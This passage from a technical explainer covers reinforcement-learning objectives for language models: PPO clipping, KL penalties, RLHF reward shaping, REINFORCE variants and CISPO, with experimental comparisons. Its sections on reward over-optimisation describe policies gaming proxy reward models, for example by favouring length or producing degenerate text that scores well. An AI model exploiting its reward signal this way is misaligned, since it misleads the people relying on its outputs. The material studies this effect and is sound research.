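The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.8. Outside the range the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective.

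Clipping alone would also remove useful gradients. Suppose a token has a positive advantage, but an update that helped other tokens has lowered its ratio to 0.7. The clipped term would be constant at 0.8 times the advantage, so it would provide no gradient to raise the ratio again. PPO avoids this by taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. The unclipped term is smaller here, so the objective keeps its gradient. PPO ignores a change in the ratio only when including it would increase the objective. The result can never exceed the unclipped surrogate, which is why Schulman and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic estimate.

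With a clip range of 0.2, the four cases outside the range are:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None: the gradient is zero |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the token more likely |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the token less likely |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None: the gradient is zero |

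The gradient is zero once the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the desired direction. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient pushes it back.

Since $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the same rule can be written as a mask on the gradient:

$$\nabla L^{\text{clip}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t m_t\,\rho_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

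The mask $m_t$ is 0 if $A_t>0$ and $\rho_t>1+\epsilon$, or if $A_t<0$ and $\rho_t<1-\epsilon$, and 1 otherwise. A token with a positive advantage contributes nothing to the gradient at a ratio of 1.3 or 13, so its own term never pulls it back towards the old policy. For a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen, the weight $\rho_t$ has no upper bound. At a ratio of 10, the downward push on its probability is weighted ten times as heavily as at a ratio of 1.

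#### The three-token example again

For the first token of the earlier example, the plain surrogate gives the modest update a gain of 0.035 and the large one a gain of 0.305. The clipped objective gives them 0.024 and 0.028. Clipping thus removes nearly all of the large update's apparent advantage over the modest one, but the large update still scores slightly higher.

The highest possible score is 0.028. To reach it, the policy has to lower the probability of token A from 0.50 to 0.40 or less and that of token B from 0.30 to 0.24 or less, which leaves at least 0.36 for C. This puts C's ratio at 1.8 or more, far outside the clip range, even though C's own gradient became zero at 1.2. The gradients that lower A and B also raise C, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

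A large update to a neural network usually moves some samples' probability ratios against their advantages, and the clipped objective then falls. Schulman and colleagues plotted the objective along the direction of the first PPO update for the simulated hopper. It peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, twice the limit of 0.01 in the TRPO experiments, and then declined. Clipped terms are constant, so the decline must come from samples whose ratios moved against their advantages.

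### When clipping has an effect

At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio and mask value is 1 and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Clipping can take effect only from the second step onwards, unless the samples came from an older policy.

The number of steps per batch therefore determines how much clipping can affect training. Lambert says one to four is common. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps, each on the whole batch, so clipping could affect the last three. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts of 64 and took one step on each. Only the first step updated the same policy that had written the answers. By the eighth part, the policy had already taken seven steps.

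Samples can also be stale before the first step. Lambert describes asynchronous systems in which the sampling software runs on slightly older parameters than the training software. Clipping can then take effect on the first step, as it can with a training-inference mismatch.

### A KL penalty in place of clipping

Schulman and colleagues also tried a second way to limit each update, which penalises the KL divergence directly:

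$$L^{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\rho_tA_t-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes a way to adjust the penalty coefficient $\beta$ after every update, which avoids having to find one good fixed value. $\beta$ doubles if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, for example, $\beta$ doubles at a divergence of 0.02, halves at 0.005, and stays the same between about 0.0067 and 0.015.

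The new coefficient applies only to the next update, so this method accepts a step that goes too far and then raises the penalty, whereas TRPO's line search would shrink or reject the step. Divergences were rarely far from the target, and $\beta$ adjusted quickly when they were. The starting value of $\beta$ and the exact thresholds made little difference.

### The 2017 experiments

The main comparison used the seven simulated robot tasks on which the unlimited surrogate had done worse than random. The team trained each variant for a million time steps, with three random seeds per task, and averaged its 21 normalised scores.

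| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon=0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta=3$ | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta=1$ | 0.71 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon=0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta=10$ | 0.69 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
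| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta=0.3$ | 0.62 |
| None | | −0.39 |

The table strongly supports having some limit, since the lowest score with any limit was 0.62. It is much weaker evidence about which limit is best. Clipping has the highest score, but a clip range of 0.3 scored lower than four of the seven penalty settings, and the gap between the best clipping result and the best penalty result (0.08) is smaller than the gap between two clip ranges (0.12). The same seven tasks were used to choose the settings and to compare the methods, and the table has no error bars.

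With a clip range of 0.2, PPO also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of these tasks. Huang and colleagues caution that subtle implementation details can greatly affect the stability of such training, so the clipped objective may not be the only reason PPO did better.

The Atari comparison covered 49 games but left out TRPO. On average reward over all of training, which favours fast learning, PPO won 30 games and ACER, a more complicated method that replays old experience, won 18. On average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

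Clipping and a KL penalty can also work together. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch and uses both in a baseline built on GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model. The KL term penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the batch. On tasks with a sparse reward at the end, removing this penalty made the error rise during training instead of fall, so clipping alone did not keep repeated passes over a batch stable there.

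### PPO as used in RLHF

RLHF adds a second KL term, which measures drift from the reference model. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient in the previous formula, although papers use the same letter for both.

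Like the policy gradient, the penalty splits into one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, sets out the resulting reward for each token. Every token receives

$$-\beta\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $p$ is its probability under the policy and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. The last token also receives $r(x,y)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same arrangement. PPO computes these rewards when it collects the batch, so they stay fixed during the gradient steps.

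Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta=0.02$. With this value, a token with probability 0.3 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model reduces the reward by 0.02 × ln 1.5, or about 0.008. A hundred such tokens reduce it by 0.81. When two answers' scores differ by that much, the reward model predicts a 69% preference for the higher-scoring one. A token increases the reward if the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does, but the average effect over the policy's answers can't be an increase.

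#### Advantages for individual tokens

PPO turns these rewards into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). The value model predicts the remaining reward $V(s_t)$ before each token. The surprise at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

$$A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

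For example, suppose a three-token answer gets a final score of 1, with no KL penalty and no discount. If the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.4 before the third, the surprises are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.60. The second token gets a positive advantage, even though the prediction fell after it, because the answer ended up scoring well.

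At $\lambda=0$, each token's advantage would be only its own surprise, so an error in the value model would directly affect the update. At $\lambda=1$, the first token's advantage would be the final score minus the first prediction, 0.5, which is unbiased but noisy. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, which halves the weight on a surprise about every 14 tokens. In a summary of 53 tokens, the longest they allowed, the last surprise still has a weight of 7% in the first token's advantage. After 500 tokens the weight is practically zero, and the early tokens' advantages reflect the final score only through the value model's predictions.

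#### Four models and their settings

A standard PPO run uses four networks:

- the policy, which writes the answers and changes with every step
- the value model, which also changes with every step
- the reward model, which stays frozen
- the reference model, which stays frozen

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the policy, value model and reward model were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value model for policies of every size, partly because training larger reward models was unstable and partly to save computation. With their 175-billion-parameter policy and a reference model of the same size, the four networks had 362 billion parameters in total, or 724 gigabytes at two bytes each. The gradients and optimiser state for the two trained networks take up additional memory. Even with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, Huang and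 colleagues moved the reference and reward models out of GPU memory on a machine with eight H100 processors.

The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, because the two tasks are similar.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the whole run | 2 million | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Answers per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
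| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Uses of each answer | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reference penalty $\beta$ | fixed or adaptive | 0.02 | 0.05 |

None of the three applied a discount to later rewards. Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. both kept the clip range of 0.2 from the robot experiments.

### Why small updates add up

In the three-token example, seven small updates together moved the policy as far as one harmful update. Clipping can't prevent this because every ratio returns to 1 at the start of each round, and the objective no longer includes the distance the policy has already moved.

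For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy moves, so its square root adds up when updates move the policy in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues' run had 500 rounds. If each round moved the policy by a KL divergence of 0.001, measured over whole answers, the total would depend on the directions of the moves. Under the same limit on each update, it would be about 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 if the directions were unrelated and about 500² × 0.001 = 250 if they were all the same.

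In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies using PPO without a reference penalty and found that divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also observed that PPO's limit on each update makes the divergence grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. This limit affects how fast the policy drifts but doesn't cap how far it can drift in total.

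Ziegler and colleagues controlled the total directly. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds had ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ to reach a chosen total:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}-\text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big).$$

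This changes $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the distance from the reference model, for example 8 nats (KL divergence in natural-logarithm units) in a test on sentiment, whereas the adaptive penalty of 2017 set a target for the distance moved in each update. The two are easy to confuse, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* attributes adaptive control of the RLHF penalty to the original PPO algorithm. It also reports that most implementations had switched to a fixed coefficient by 2024.

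### Drift and reward over-optimisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested whether a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy drifts. The team trained policies against one reward model with different penalty strengths, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

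Gao and colleagues measured the effect in more detail by replacing the labelers with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under PPO followed

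$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficients. The score rises, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\alpha$ barely changed and $\beta$ fell steadily, so the peak came later and was higher. A better reward model can tolerate more drift.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each constant. A noisy proxy wastes part of the optimisation on noise, which lowers $\alpha$ but can't by itself make the gold score fall. They expect the fall to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after extra length has stopped helping.

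#### What the reference penalty does

Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift, which might be expected to reduce over-optimisation, acted much like ending training early. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and training with a penalty followed the same curve but stopped earlier on it. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

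Ouyang and colleagues nonetheless got poor results both with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2, and the best results with values of 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues, who had a gold score for every point of the run and could see where it peaked. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps without such a score can easily go past the peak, so it benefits from using a penalty as a form of early stopping.

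A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy stops drifting before its outputs degrade, though. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85, with the usual coefficient of 0.05. The penalty reduced their reward by only about 2.5 and 4.3 points, and their total reward was still higher than in the other runs. Their summaries had degenerated into words strung together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The cause was probably the reward model, which at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 77% at 6.9 billion parameters.

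No single KL divergence from the original model is safe for all methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only about 5.9 for a thousand answers. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence for a similar amount of optimisation, because a policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward.

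#### Evidence since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted well and had half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs without PPO, so clipping can't be its cause.

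*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that reward-model size also mattered in practice when setting the penalty coefficient. Runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with a lower coefficient, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, while runs with smaller reward models did not.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most about

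$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. More drift than about $\log(pM)$ goes beyond what the data can support.

Because of the logarithm, allowing a little more drift takes much more data. Aouad and colleagues raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Under the formula with $p=1$, this 500-fold increase raises the useful budget from 6.4 to 12.6 nats and the attainable gain by 40%. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly with $M$. The experiments used best-of-$n$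 sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't give a budget for PPO, which uses divergence less efficiently.

Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy drifts. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels during training, and on Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed set of labels. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ stages, with a fresh reward model for each, raises the gold score by $\beta d\log k$, assuming the constants stay the same across stages.

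*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during PPO and corrects its training for the change in the policy. It also uses the policy from the previous stage as the reference for the KL penalty. Tuning the KL coefficient in ordinary PPO improved the gold score, but not to the level of this method. Retraining the reward model changes the curve itself, while tuning the penalty with a fixed reward model only changes where on the curve training stops.

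### Why some training on verifiable rewards drops the penalty

A reliable automatic check removes the main reason for staying near the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, drops the reference penalty and rewards each answer with +1 or −1 according to whether it is correct. The paper argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, but this doesn't by itself show that moving far is safe. The accurate reward is a stronger argument for dropping the penalty, though the paper gives it separately, as its reason for not using a reward model.

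A strong penalty can also hold back learning. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points compared with GRPO, while a coefficient of 0.001 preserved it. This result gives no reason to remove a weak penalty, though removing it would save the memory and computation used by the reference model.

*SAGE* (2026) explains the cost by the form of the ideal solution. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

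$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Two correct answers have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model produces one 10,000 times more often than the other, so does the ideal policy, for any value of $\beta$. An unusual but valid line of reasoning therefore stays as rare relative to the common one as it was before training.

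The same property can be an argument for keeping the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that always gives one memorised correct answer scores as well as a policy that gives many different correct answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy given by the formula approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which keeps their variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends thinking of the penalty as a way to match a target distribution. Whether to keep it then depends on whether the aim is to preserve the reference model's range of solutions or to move beyond it.

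Without the reference penalty, clipping is the only part of PPO's objective that restrains the policy. If the system also takes just one gradient step on each fresh batch, clipping has no effect, and only the size of that step limits the update.

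## The case for no limit on each update: REINFORCE and its variants

Removing the probability ratio and the clip range from PPO's policy update leaves REINFORCE, the policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Defenders of REINFORCE argue that language models mostly don't have the problem PPO solves. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on small networks that learned robot control from scratch, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already writes competent answers and typically uses learning rates around one millionth.

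In 2024, researchers at Cohere argued that clipping has almost no effect in RLHF because updates rarely leave the clip range. In 2025, the developers of a reasoning model objected that when updates do leave the range, clipping discards the gradient from some of the most useful tokens.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

In RLHF, REINFORCE usually treats the whole answer as one action. The reward $R$ is the reward model's score minus the reference penalty for the whole answer. Every token gets the same advantage, which leaves only the baseline to choose.

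The leave-one-out version, RLOO, samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}R_i.$$

For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, this gives:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

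The update makes answers 1 and 4 more likely and answers 2 and 3 less likely, with equal weight on each. If only the first answer had succeeded, its advantage would be +1 and the others' would be −1/3, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often on hard prompts, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all four attempts 96% of the time.

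Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient correct on average, because a baseline adds nothing to the gradient on average only if it doesn't depend on the action being scored. Using the average of all four rewards as the baseline would give advantages of ±1/2. Lambert shows that, for $K$ answers, the two sets of advantages differ by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, here 4/3, so using the full average shortens the step without changing its direction. GRPO subtracts the full average and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives ±1 in this example.

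RLOO needs no value model, so a standard run holds three networks in memory instead of four. But it has to sample several answers per prompt, and it doesn't identify which tokens in an answer contributed to the reward.

### "Back to Basics"

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought this argument into RLHF. After the first token of an answer, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They reasoned that with so few likely choices, gradient estimates should be less noisy than in other reinforcement learning problems, and destructive updates should be rare.

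The team tested this on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering users in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). They used Pythia-6.9B for both and repeated the dialogue task with Llama-7B.

They then removed parts of PPO. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of model and dataset, and turning it off for both the policy and the value model made no meaningful difference to the reward during training. When they also removed the probability ratio and set $\lambda=1$ in the advantage estimates, PPO became what they call the vanilla policy gradient, and rewards, if anything, rose slightly.

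The low clipping rate depends on the settings. The team used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and took two gradient steps per batch. Clipping could take effect only on the second step, so if the average covers both, the rate on the second step could have been close to 10%.

GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won:

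| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. RLOO beat both DPO and PPO in every column. Even REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline beat PPO by 3 to 23 points.

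These win rates are weak evidence about clipping, however, because PPO also differed from the other methods in how it estimated advantages, and that mattered more. When the team lowered $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0, so that PPO relied more on its value model, the reward fell steadily. The PPO run with Llama also seems to have gone wrong. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap in win rate. The test that switched clipping off is better evidence, and it showed that clipping was unnecessary at this learning rate with two steps per batch.

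Ahmadian and colleagues still penalized the policy for drifting from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. They called this penalty crucial for keeping the text coherent.

### Later work with one update per batch

NVIDIA has since used the simplest version of this approach in several reasoning models. For *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the team sampled 8 or 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, took one gradient step on those 1,024 or 2,048 answers, and sampled again. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe taking one step per batch in every reinforcement learning stage, including RLHF. All three models were trained without a reference penalty. Because each batch is used for only one step, every ratio equals 1, and GRPO's objective reduces to REINFORCE with normalised rewards. The teams chose single updates for stability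 and to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on so few choices that it stops exploring. The two Cascade reports also cite higher accuracy.

This approach uses samples inefficiently. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises it for relying on one noisy gradient estimate per batch and discarding information that further steps could use. Many teams therefore take several steps per batch or keep sampling while the model trains, which moves the ratios away from 1.

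### Capping the weight instead of dropping the token

Plain importance weighting multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio $\rho_t$, however large. Truncated importance sampling, a statistical method from 2008, replaces the weight with $\min(\rho_t,c)$ for some cap $c$. Lowering the cap reduces noise in the gradient but adds bias.

*LlamaRL* (2025), a system that samples and trains at the same time, applied such a cap in May 2025. Its developers argued that PPO's clipping comes from the trust-region formulation, which doesn't quite match asynchronous training. A month later, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, introduced a similar method called CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization). Apart from averaging over tokens, CISPO maximises

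$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,c)\big)\,A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the weight constant during differentiation. The gradient for each token is therefore $\min(\rho_t,c)\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which doesn't drop to zero when the ratio passes the cap.

#### One token with a ratio of 3

Suppose the old policy gave the token "Wait" a probability of 0.01, and earlier steps on the same batch have raised it to 0.03, so the probability ratio is 3. The answer was correct and the advantage is +1.

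With a clip range of 0.2, PPO clips this token's term at 1.2, so the term's gradient has been zero since the token's probability passed 0.012. Plain importance weighting multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by 3. CISPO with a cap of 2 multiplies it by 2, so it keeps making the token more likely. With a cap of 5, it would use the full weight of 3.

The table gives this multiplier for other cases as well. A positive number makes the token more likely.

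| Ratio | Advantage | Plain importance weighting | PPO, clip range 0.2 | CISPO, cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

When a token has become more likely despite a negative advantage, CISPO corrects it more gently than PPO does. In the two cases where PPO's gradient is zero, CISPO keeps pushing the policy away from the old one. The cap limits the strength of each push but not how far the token's probability can move. The MiniMax team says that CISPO abandons the trust region, but their report also gives a general formula with a mask for each token, which can restore PPO's rule.

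### Why rare tokens matter in reasoning

MiniMax developed CISPO after GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning in early experiments. The team traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark where a model reconsiders its approach, but the base model gave them low probabilities. A rare token's ratio can rise quickly, and these tokens' ratios tended to exceed the clip range after the first update.

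MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so a token clipped after the first round could be left out of the other 15. DAPO had raised the upper end of the clip range to help rare tokens, but MiniMax found this less effective with so many rounds.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with "Back to Basics", which found that clipping was rare. The settings probably account for the difference, since Ahmadian and colleagues took two steps per batch from a fine-tuned model, while MiniMax took many more and saw the problem when training from a base model. Clipping could also cause a real loss at a rate below 5% if the clipped tokens included most of the turning points in an argument.

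### The evidence for CISPO

The MiniMax team compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same mathematics data. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, CISPO outscored both after the same number of steps and matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. The full reinforcement learning run for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 processors. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company's next generation of models uses the same method, with a cap on the weight and a lower bound of zero.

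A much larger comparison came from outside the company. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted a curve to each run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

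Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run is halfway from $R_0$ to $R_{\max}$, and a larger $B$ means a steeper rise around that point. Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a recipe can be ahead early and still finish with a lower pass rate.

In the first round of tests, the team changed one part of a baseline that used DAPO's clipping. Switching to either CISPO or GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer, raised the ceiling by a large margin. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training and ran for about 7,000 GPU-hours before becoming unstable, compared with about 3,500 for the baseline and 5,000 for DAPO with a retuned clip range.

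The result was more modest in the second round, where the team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching from CISPO back to DAPO's clipping changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error. DAPO was slower, though, with $B=1.77$ compared with 2.01 for CISPO. If both curves had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain.

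CISPO was also easier to tune. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave much the same performance, whereas changing DAPO's upper clip limit changed its performance ceiling. GSPO was also robust to different settings, but several of its runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't fix the problem on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

Khatri and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed that curve closely. Scout also trained stably, with a fitted ceiling of 0.71. This is the strongest evidence that a long run can work without PPO's clipping. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites the comparison when describing its use of CISPO.

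ScaleRL also limited how old the samples could be, computed the final layer at higher precision and cut off overlong reasoning, so the long run doesn't show that the cap alone kept training stable. DAPO reached a similar ceiling inside the same recipe, so the results don't support the claim that clipping prevents a model from learning. They favor CISPO at this scale because it needs less compute and less tuning.

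### When the argument would fail

**Small steps and recent samples.** ScaleRL used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and let training run at most eight updates ahead of sampling. Its optimiser, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so 7,400 steps could move a parameter by only about 0.004. But small changes to billions of parameters can still change the policy a lot, which is why TRPO measures the change in the policy. Training can also collapse at low learning rates, as Qi and colleagues saw with both CISPO and uncapped importance weighting in tests with a small model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also reports a collapse of REINFORCE without clipping.

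NVIDIA's single-update method assumes that the policy being trained is the same one that generated the answers. This assumption fails even on a fresh batch if the training and inference software compute different probabilities for the same tokens, and a method that omits the probability ratio cannot correct for the difference. Computing the final layer at higher precision reduces this mismatch, and in the ScaleRL baseline it raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

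CISPO's cap only limits large weights, so it does little to restrain updates that make a common token less likely. Suppose a token with a negative advantage starts at a probability of 0.9. PPO with a clip range of 0.2 stops pushing the probability down at 0.72. CISPO's weight shrinks along with the probability, but it is still half its original value when the probability reaches 0.45.

*ARLArena* (2026) tested CISPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out through text. Some negative samples made training unstable, and neither a stronger reference penalty nor a larger batch solved the problem. Masking out those samples raised the success rate from about 54% to 79%. This fix kept CISPO's capped weights but brought back a rule for discarding some updates.

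## The case for limiting divergence without curvature

PPO discards an update when the sampled token's probability ratio has moved too far, while CISPO keeps every update. Other researchers accept TRPO's premise that each update should stay within a set divergence of the policy that generated the samples, and reject only its use of a Fisher matrix, conjugate gradient and line search to enforce that limit. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the training software can measure the divergence at each position directly.

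### One sample of the total variation

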